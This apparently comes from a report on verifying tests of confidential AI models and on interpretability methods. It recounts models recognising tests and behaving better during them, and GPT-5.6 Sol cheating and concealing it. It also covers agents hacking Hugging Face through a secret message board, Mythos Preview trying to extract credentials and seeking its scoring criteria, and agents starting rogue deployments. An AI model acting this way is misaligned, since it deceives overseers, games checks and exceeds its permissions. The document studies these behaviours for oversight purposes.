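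Hashes make it harder for a developer to secretly replace the tested model with another. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the deployed model also runs in an enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the public log and does not start the model if they differ. Each customer can get a signed statement linking the reply to the tested model and its score. South and colleagues instead propose occasional challenges, in which a customer or auditor picks a past reply and asks the developer to prove that the tested weights produced it. If a developer secretly used a cheaper model for 5 per cent of requests, 59 randomly chosen challenges would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those requests. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU could prove 59 short replies in under 10 minutes, but only if the developer served the whole-number version of the model.

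Any further training changes the weights and therefore their hash, even if the training only corrects the model's spelling. If the hashes don't match, an auditor knows that the model has changed but not whether the change matters. Developers update their models often, so they should agree with testers beforehand on which tests to repeat after an update.

Other changes leave the hash intact. The developer can rewrite the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a customer's question, and make the same weights more or less likely to help with an attack. It can also add or remove safety filters. If the specialists tested the model with its filters on and the developer later loosens them, their report will make the product look safer than it is. The developer can also connect new tools or let the model reason for longer, and either change may let it complete attacks that it couldn't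 complete in the test.

An enclave could cover prompts and filters if the developer put them inside it and included them in the hash. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is an early attempt to extend proofs to hidden prompts, without revealing them, and to numerical precision and the amount of reasoning a customer has paid for. Proving one test case on a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and part of the argument that the fastest version does not leak secret information is unfinished.

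Lim and Yong write that a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name", so someone must also record which hash belongs to which product. If only the developer keeps that list, it can assign a tested hash to a product that runs on different weights. The testers should therefore record the hash themselves and publish it in their report.

Even if the tested and deployed models are identical, they may not behave the same way. Volkswagen's diesel cars had the same engines in emissions tests as on the road, but their software detected the tests and reduced emissions during them. Similarly, a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would pass every identity check, because its weights would be the same after deployment.

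### Questions and willingness

A proof that a model scored 2 per cent on a test is of little use if the test was poor. South and colleagues acknowledge that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the specialists' practice network had no weak point that any attacker could use, an enclave would correctly certify that the model had failed to break in, but the result would not measure the model's ability. The certificate might even do harm, because readers could mistake a guarantee that the score was calculated correctly for a guarantee that the model is safe. Enclaves and proofs also work best with fixed questions that a program can score, whereas many of the most useful discoveries come from a person noticing something odd and following it up. The specialists would probably learn more about the claim about networks from three weeks on the developer's premises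 than from any enclave or proof system available in 2026.

None of these tools can make a developer take part in voluntary testing or finish it. Lim and Yong note that a company may refuse to continue once it sees which part of a calculation it has to prove, and that somebody else must decide the consequences. An enclave that sends its result straight to a public log makes a bad result harder to hide, but whoever runs the machine could disconnect it before the result is sent, and Schnabl and colleagues' design does not try to prevent that.

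Ticong found no announced plan to use FlashProve in Anthropic's commercial services, and a notice on FlashProve's public code says that nobody maintains it. A developer could take a much simpler step now by computing a hash of the model's weights on the day of a test, which takes very little computation and reveals nothing useful to a rival. If the testers published the hash, a regulator or court with access to the deployed model could later check whether its weights were the ones tested.

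## What completed tests of confidential models found and withheld

Completed tests of confidential models have mostly used simpler arrangements than enclaves and proofs. Evaluators sent the model questions, read documents the developer chose to share, or worked in the developer's offices for days or weeks. Evaluators with deeper access generally reached more important conclusions, but readers could check less of the reasoning behind them.

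### Short tests before release

Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* summarises 16 assessments of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between August 2024 and July 2026, most of them in a single sentence. Several results are unflattering. An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had previously studied, and Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests at the highest rate Apollo had seen. Apollo groups these results under the developers' system cards, so developers evidently allow some unflattering results to be published. A bad result about an early snapshot probably harms a developer less than one about the finished product, because the developer can say it has since fixed the problem.

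Apollo's recent conclusions about OpenAI's models are mostly comparisons. It found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the baseline models, and it had reached much the same conclusion about GPT-5.5. Comparisons suit a short test because the testers can run the same scenarios on each model without deciding how much deception is acceptable. But small increases can add up. If each of four successive models deceived people 10 per cent more often than the one before, no single comparison might look alarming, but the fourth model would deceive people 46 per cent more often than the original model. Keeping one old model as a permanent baseline would guard against missing the total increase.

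In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo's list gives no reason, but it is useful for readers to know about the refusal, because many would have assumed Apollo was satisfied with the checkpoint if they had known only that Apollo examined it.

UK AISI also disclosed that it could not properly test whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The article concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That seems right about the safeguards, since a developer can undo a good result by changing the configuration after the last test. But it is too sweeping about the whole model, because Apollo had tested a representative final checkpoint for deception and sabotage. The article's stronger objection is that a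 company has no obligation to act on what such testers find.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol but still could not produce a reliable figure. According to its June 2026 report (METR, 2026), OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, a view of the raw chain of thought, and updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person needs for the task. But the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested using the same agent software, and the measured time horizon depended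 on how METR counted the cheating.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

By METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, the model could do about a day and a half of skilled work. If cheating counts as success, the figure is more than six weeks. The standard method may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed, which helps to explain an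 interval that extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

The problem was in the tasks, so more access to the model would probably not have helped much. METR would have had to fix the faults that the model exploited and then retest the model. Even then, a change of wording might change the score, because METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

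METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was a sensible use of the available evidence, but METR's own test could not confirm OpenAI's scores.

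METR also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing what it had done, and OpenAI had told METR, so METR thought OpenAI would probably have noticed more dangerous tendencies too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because they could have learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release test cannot determine whether training has made a model better behaved or only better at evading monitors, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

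Under the NDA, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that these reviewers would check only for confidential material, and it says their review didn't change its conclusions or tone. However, OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. It also published all three estimates, which showed how much the result depended on its choice of method.

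### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Evaluators who review a developer's argument need to see what the developer based it on, including whatever the developer left out of the published version, but they don't need a reliable measurement of the model.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its report with and without redactions. In the report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR could compare the drafts to see whether the redacted passages supported or weakened that argument, which someone with only the redacted draft cannot do.

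METR had similar access to Anthropic's February 2026 report and read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic added an unpublished supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results of its monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating research, and the questions from its staff survey.

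In May 2026, METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in that survey. METR's other objection, which turned out to be more important, was that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Six months later, METR reported that something like this was happening at Anthropic.

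Outsiders can check much of such a review. They can read most of Anthropic's argument and most of METR's objections, and can judge without seeing the confidential model whether a survey included too few people or an argument left out a possibility. They still have to trust METR that the five missing passages did not answer its objections.

SecureBio's review of Anthropic's August report was still under way in mid-October 2026. Reuters reported that the review covers the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has to approve the review, and the subject gives the company unusually good reasons to cut technical detail.

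### Four companies in one assessment

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving.

METR examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents were able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected them to become substantially more capable of this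 in the following months.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but all four saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

METR acknowledged that it had made compromises, including letting a company leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Since the private reports came before that approval, a company could have read an alarming report about itself and withdrawn without the public knowing. None of the four withdrew, but if a fifth company had started and then left, the same rule would have hidden its departure.

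The companies also removed a number of details that METR thought interesting and that supported its main claims. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so a fair amount of evidence could be missing even if METR was right that nothing else important was. It contested redactions only when it had a relatively strong reason, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

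METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, as any careful writer would. Readers can't judge whether it was equally strict with claims that flattered the companies. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on safety or ability. That may have been necessary to persuade four rivals to take part, but a customer or regulator would have wanted to know which company had the weakest controls, and METR was in an unusually good position to tell them.

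### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how its agents came to attack Hugging Face, but they needed six days over three visits. According to Reuters, OpenAI produced a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data.

If they had kept to the original plan, their report would have relied on an incomplete record. Investigators can notice a missing file when another file refers to it, such as a reply to a missing message, but they may have nothing that refers to an entire missing session. The three specialists testing whether a model can break into a company's network could face the same problem. Before reading any transcripts, they could ask the developer how many sessions it recorded in the period and compare that number with how many they received.

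According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also asked the two groups to look only at 7 to 13 July, when many of the key events took place. Their 91-page report focuses on how the agents used a secret message board to work together, which OpenAI had disclosed at a security conference three weeks earlier. OpenAI's own 37-page report, published the same day, covers what happened before the attack and in the days after it.

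Readers can therefore compare two accounts of that week, but they have only OpenAI's account of events outside it. The attack exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's supervision of its agents, which were hacking Hugging Face without the company's knowledge. An investigation of one week cannot fully establish how those weaknesses arose or whether OpenAI responded well once it found out.

The researchers admitted that they worried about deterring future invitations. This makes their report more believable in one respect, because people trying to hide their bias would be unlikely to volunteer it, but it also makes their praise for the access OpenAI eventually gave them weaker evidence. Readers also can't tell how much the researchers changed the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. A list of the edits OpenAI asked for, with any confidential text removed, would have let readers judge whether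 a serious finding had been made less prominent.

### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

METR's most extensive known access came in its assessment of research at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic has defined a threshold at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By the time it gets there, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In August it said that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to examine that claim, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

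According to METR's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, counts of code written, and internal surveys. It also conducted about 15 interviews and met frequently with two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the acceleration. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

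METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true multiple near 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

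METR's overall range is wider because it also reflects doubts about what the index measures. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in other work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. The estimate could instead be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

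The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks that with public models alone, someone could still have argued that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models' scores make that argument much harder to defend. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement while those models remain secret.

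#### Comparison with Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and its card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The estimates are consistent, since 1.9 is above Anthropic's minimum of 1.5 and METR's interval includes 1.7. The differences still matter because Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, that the company appeared to have already crossed that threshold.

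That depends partly on how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other developments, such as hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level, just short of two. If progress has tripled, AI alone would have raised it to about 2.6 times. So if Anthropic counts only the part due to AI, the answer may depend on the 80 per cent figure, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

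Staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals do not make a company equally faster. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, doing the other half 12 times as fast would make the whole project only about 1.85 times as fast. The employees could therefore be right about their own work even if Anthropic's progress only doubled.

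#### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, the detailed description of the data METR had seen, and the analysis of possible bottlenecks to progress. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that the redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates, and that METR's team had some internal disagreements. A German reprint of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions a table in which METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

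The redactions probably hurt the finding on bottlenecks most. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would significantly slow progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its assessment. The analysis was redacted, so readers can't see what changed METR's mind, which might have helped them judge whether it was likely to change again.

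Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and added that helping other developers go faster would increase the risks that worried METR. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy.

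There are some reasons to believe the result despite the redactions. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its expectations. It is also unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome rapid progress. But a high figure was also a sign that its safety precautions were due, and it came only weeks after its chief executive had called for slower development. However, none of this shows that the data METR received were complete.

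Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wanted Congress to obtain the full report. As a less drastic check, a second group of experts could read the 100 pages under the same NDA and state whether they would have reached the same conclusions. Rivals would learn nothing about Anthropic's methods, and the public would no longer depend on one team's reading of ambiguous evidence.

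### The cases compared

| Case | What the testers saw, and for how long | Main conclusion | What readers did not see | Whether the testers could say so | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI on GPT-5.5's safeguards | No proper test of the final configuration; time not reported | It could not verify that the final safeguards worked | Not reported | It disclosed the gap | Nothing about the final configuration |
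| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Final and "railfree" versions, raw chain of thought; time not reported | No robust time horizon; unable to fully automate AI research | Benchmark scores and incident details that OpenAI shared | It disclosed OpenAI's approval right | How the estimate changed with the treatment of cheating |
| METR on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Five removed passages, later an internal supplement; time not reported | One section did not adequately support its conclusion | The passages and the supplement | Yes | Most of the argument and the objections |
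| METR on four companies | Internal models and non-public information; four weeks | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones | Private reports and some supporting details | Yes, but it noted only redactions it judged highly relevant | The reasoning, but little of the internal evidence |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Transcripts from one week in July; six days | How the agents worked together | Non-public information and earlier drafts | Yes | OpenAI's own account of the same week |
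| METR on research at Anthropic | Unreleased models' scores, internal records, about 15 interviews; 11 weeks | Progress about twice as fast, mostly because of AI | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Yes | The published trend in benchmark scores |
| SecureBio on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | One chapter; still under way in mid-October | None yet | Not yet known | No right reported | Nothing yet |

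In the completed tests, developers mostly allowed testers to publish their conclusions but removed the supporting evidence. They had the strongest commercial reasons to remove evidence where testers had seen the most, which is why readers could check less of METR's 11 weeks of work at Anthropic than of its review of a risk report. Testers with deep access can sometimes still publish findings that readers can check. METR's best objections to the risk report concerned sample size and a gap in the logic, and it could publish both without revealing secrets. Testers who want readers to follow their reasoning should look for arguments like these, even when they have better evidence that they can't publish.

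The table also leaves out any test that a developer kept secret. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of them in partnership with developers, but it includes only those that led to public reports.

METR ran or helped run the tests in five of the seven cases. It has been unusually open about its compromises, and it has criticised companies whose cooperation it needs. But if its researchers share a mistaken assumption, for example about how to measure progress or which redactions matter, that mistake could affect most of what the public knows about these models, and few other people have seen enough to notice it.

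## How interpretability evaluations work and how reliable they are

Developers can also run interpretability evaluations on their own models and publish the results. These evaluations draw conclusions from a model's internal activations as well as its outputs. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, but it may be less able to disguise the calculations behind its answers. Methods differ in how much they detect, which researchers have measured by planting problems in models and counting how many their tools find.

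### What activations are

A language model splits text into tokens. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and updates it in a series of layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes this vector as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector contains little more than the identity of the token. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers to score every token that might come next. The values the model computes along the way are called activations. It computes new ones for every text, but its weights stay the same once training ends.

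Most interpretability methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's activation vectors. If h is an activation vector and v is a vector of length one in the direction for concealment, then h · v (multiply the matching numbers and add the results) measures how much concealment the activation contains. The assumption often works well, but some concepts may not have a direction of their own.

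Suppose the three specialists watch their confidential model switch off the program that records its actions. The command looks the same whether the model is hiding an attack or freeing up memory. They hope the model's activations will differ between the two cases.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads an activation and estimates the probability that some label applies:

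p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here w is a list of numbers as long as h, and b is a single number. Training adjusts both until p is high for examples with the label and low for the others. If w · h + b is 2, the probability is 88 per cent, and if it is −2, 12 per cent. The specialists could train a probe on 500 transcripts in which they had told the model to conceal a step and 500 in which it performed the same step openly. They could then run the probe on the moment when the model switched off its recorder.

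A successful probe shows that a simple rule can recover the label from the activations, at least for text like the training examples, but not that the model uses the information. The most common mistake is for the probe to learn something that merely accompanies the label. If most of the concealment transcripts contained the word "quietly", the specialists might have built a detector for that word rather than for concealment. Probes also tend to fail on unfamiliar cases, as Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors did on new kinds of lies.

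### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need labelled examples, which nobody has for a problem that nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of parts, called features, chosen from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The first step turns the activation h into a list f of feature strengths, using ReLU to replace negative numbers with zero. The second step uses those strengths to build ĥ, an approximation of h. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣfᵢ. The first term penalises a poor approximation, and the second penalises using many features, so only a few are active at a time. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature, for example "security bypass".

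When a feature is active, the current activation has something in common with the passages that activated the feature before. Researchers name the feature based on their interpretation of those passages. A feature called "deception" may become active because the model is planning to deceive someone or because it is reading a spy novel. Misses are harder to notice, because the dictionary may have no feature for the concept that matters, or the concept may lie in the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

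### Steering

Researchers can test whether a direction v affects behaviour by changing the activation h while the model runs. To add a concept, they replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. To remove it, they replace h with h − (h · v)v, which leaves no component along v. The direction can come from an autoencoder feature, or from subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set.

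If the specialists removed a "concealment" direction and the model stopped switching off its recorder, they would have evidence that the direction helped cause the behaviour. A probe or an autoencoder alone cannot provide this evidence. However, a large change to the model's activations can put it into a state that no real text would produce, and the specialists might mistake the resulting damage for an effect of removing concealment. They should test this by making equally large changes in random directions. If those changes stop the behaviour just as often, the "concealment" direction has no special role.

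### Turning activations into text

The newest methods produce text that a person can read directly. In a natural language autoencoder, one model (the verbaliser) turns an activation h into a written description z, and a second (the reconstructor) produces an estimate of h, ĥ, from z alone. Anthropic trains the two together to minimise the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², as *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* explains. A vague description makes h harder to recover, so training favours informative ones.

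However, the score doesn't directly reward truth. A description can score well despite an invented detail if the reconstructor ignores that detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview warns that the verbaliser may make up details about the text the model is reading. Anthropic treats a concept as solidly supported only if the verbaliser mentions it consistently, especially at several tokens. A single striking sentence about what a model is "thinking" is therefore weak evidence.

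Comparing different kinds of text can help show whether the verbaliser simply tends to write about evaluations. On 26 per cent of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, its descriptions indicated that the model was in an evaluation. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives a figure below 1 per cent for real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on them. If the verbaliser simply tended to write about evaluations, it should have done so for these conversations too. But programming problems differ from most conversations in many ways, so a comparison with real programming work would be more convincing.

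### What developers have published

The 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was Anthropic's first to include safety evaluations that used mechanistic interpretability tools, which examine how a model computes its answers. Researchers gave the model emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, features connected with artificial or test-like situations became active. When the researchers suppressed those features by steering, the model talked about tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. In one evaluation, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to 8 per cent.

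The experiment suggested that Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was partly due to the model recognizing the test. It did not show that the model was secretly dangerous, because even after steering, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Black-box testers could have suspected that recognizing the test improved the score, but they would have struggled to estimate how much.

A similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 was harder to interpret. Suppressing recognition of tests modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, according to the passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that the model might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or that it might consider whether a request is a test as part of how it recognises misuse, including with real customers. Steering also reduced the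 model's statements about being tested more than its unspoken recognition of tests, so the effect may have been modest partly because that recognition was not fully suppressed.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to search for problems during training. An automated system chose features that matched a prepared list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts from training and flagged any where one of these features was more active than in 99 per cent of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. Anthropic discarded groups where a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception, and people examined the most worrying groups that remained.

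The search found some real problems. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model looked through files for its scoring criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it did so. The solution was valid, and a reader of the transcript might have seen nothing wrong. But Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for ignoring a restriction, while it represented doing so as wrong, could teach it to ignore other restrictions.

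By design, each feature flags about 1 in 100 ordinary transcripts. In a sample of 100,000, that is about 1,000 flags per feature, even if nothing is wrong. The number of flags is therefore a poor measure of how common a problem is, and Anthropic depends on Claude to sort the flags correctly. The system also cannot search for a concept missing from the list. Anthropic did at least avoid using the features directly as a training signal. A model punished whenever a "deception" feature is active may learn to deceive without activating it, and the feature would then no longer be a reliable way to detect deception.

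Anthropic repeated this kind of monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7, so it has become fairly routine there. But the company's system cards also draw broader conclusions from broader evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 refers to a separate risk report for the company's judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. That judgement is not a measurement of the model's activations.

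OpenAI has also published interpretability research, including *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), which used sparse autoencoders to find features linked to problematic behaviour. Its system cards are much shorter than Anthropic's, and Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* calls the card for that model "stingy" by comparison. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has contributed some of the most useful evidence on when interpretability methods fail.

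### An analysis of Claude Mythos Preview

One of Anthropic's longest published analyses covers Mythos Preview, a model that few people could use. Anthropic gave access only to partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive cybersecurity, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It still published a system card, the first time it had done so without making the model generally available.

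Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive or overly aggressive actions to complete a task. Anthropic wanted to know what was happening inside the model when they did. In one case, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When the model reported this, the user replied that it had managed to sign before. The model then searched the file system for credentials, read the code that handled them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

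Anthropic measured the model's activations during this episode with a sparse autoencoder and a verbaliser. A feature related to security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected the supervising program, and grew stronger as the model searched the memory. A feature for unsafe code peaked when the model suggested using low-level tools to copy the memory. The verbaliser's output included the phrase "a secret exfiltration mechanism". Features for persisting after failure and for changing approach were also active. Anthropic speculated that the model's drive to finish the user's task had outweighed its assessment of the risk.

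These measurements only show what was active at the time, so the researchers also steered the model's activations across a wider set of destructive actions. Steering towards positive emotions made such actions more likely, while steering towards negative emotions, or towards a rigorous and systematic personality, made them less likely. Features for transgression encouraged the action in some situations, but in others they seemed to lead the model to identify the action as a transgression and not take it. A developer who removed a "transgression" feature could therefore make destructive actions more likely.

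Anthropic cautioned that it had studied early versions of the model, and believed that the final version behaved this way much less often and less severely. Many of the behaviours were present before the later stages of training. Anthropic traced some of the rest to training examples that rewarded them, but found it difficult to explain the changes by any more general internal mechanism. It also said that in the credentials case, the features and descriptions showed that the model represented its actions as risky or possibly out of bounds, but did not clearly show that it knew they were wrong.

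In the summary of the Claude Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic states that its interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware" that some of its actions are transgressive. Active features and a steering experiment can show that a model represents an action in a certain way and that the representation affects what it does, but "aware" suggests more than this to most readers.

The analysis also started from behaviour that Anthropic already knew about. The transcript plainly showed the model searching for credentials. Interpretability helped to explain why it did so, which is useful for fixing the problem, but we can infer little from this about whether the same tools would have found an incident whose transcript looked harmless.

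### Words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens, a method Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, is meant to reveal information that doesn't appear in a model's output. It aims to identify which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, across many contexts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarizes the method in plain language.

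They made this precise by asking what happens to the final layer if someone changes an activation slightly. Let h_ℓ,t be the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and let h_final,t′ be the activation at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t is a table of numbers, called a Jacobian, that describes how a small change in the first affects the second. The researchers averaged this table over tokens and over 1,000 prompts:

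J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual last step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. The averaging removes much of what is specific to a single prompt and leaves the model's general readiness to use a word.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. The lens showed "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as words such as "halfway" and "done" that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. In safety evaluations, it showed "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's output mentioned neither, and sometimes "fake" or "fictional" when the model seemed to recognise a test. Removing the "fake" and "fictional" representations could bring out previously unseen harmful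 tendencies.

The lens also produced words that hinted at the misbehavior of two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. It showed "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for one trained to write malicious code. In an evaluation of a confidential model, such words give the developer a list of suspicions to test with steering or new prompts. Two successes are encouraging but too few to estimate a detection rate.

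A clean reading rules out much less, because the basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token and its readings in roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues call it an approximate and incomplete tool. They also found that when they suppressed the representations the lens detects, a model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, although it struggled with more complex reasoning. The lens therefore seems more likely to reveal a careful plan to deceive than a bad habit that works automatically, which might never appear in it.

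*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reaches a similar view. The reviewer expects the lens to be useful mostly for generating hypotheses, with many false positives, and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation. Outsiders cannot repeat the readings from Claude, but they can try the method on models with public weights, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* does with a small example.

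### Comparisons with simpler methods

An interpretability method may work and still perform worse than a simpler one. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes were better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than detectors built from sparse autoencoder features. The tests included requests unlike the ones in the training data. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *The Story So Far* reports that attempts to use these features for practical work such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods.

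Google DeepMind's result is strong evidence against using a sparse autoencoder to find something for which labelled examples exist. It is weaker evidence against using one to find problems that nobody has identified, because researchers cannot train a probe for those. Anthropic's monitoring is an intermediate case, since it starts from known concepts but looks for unexpected episodes.

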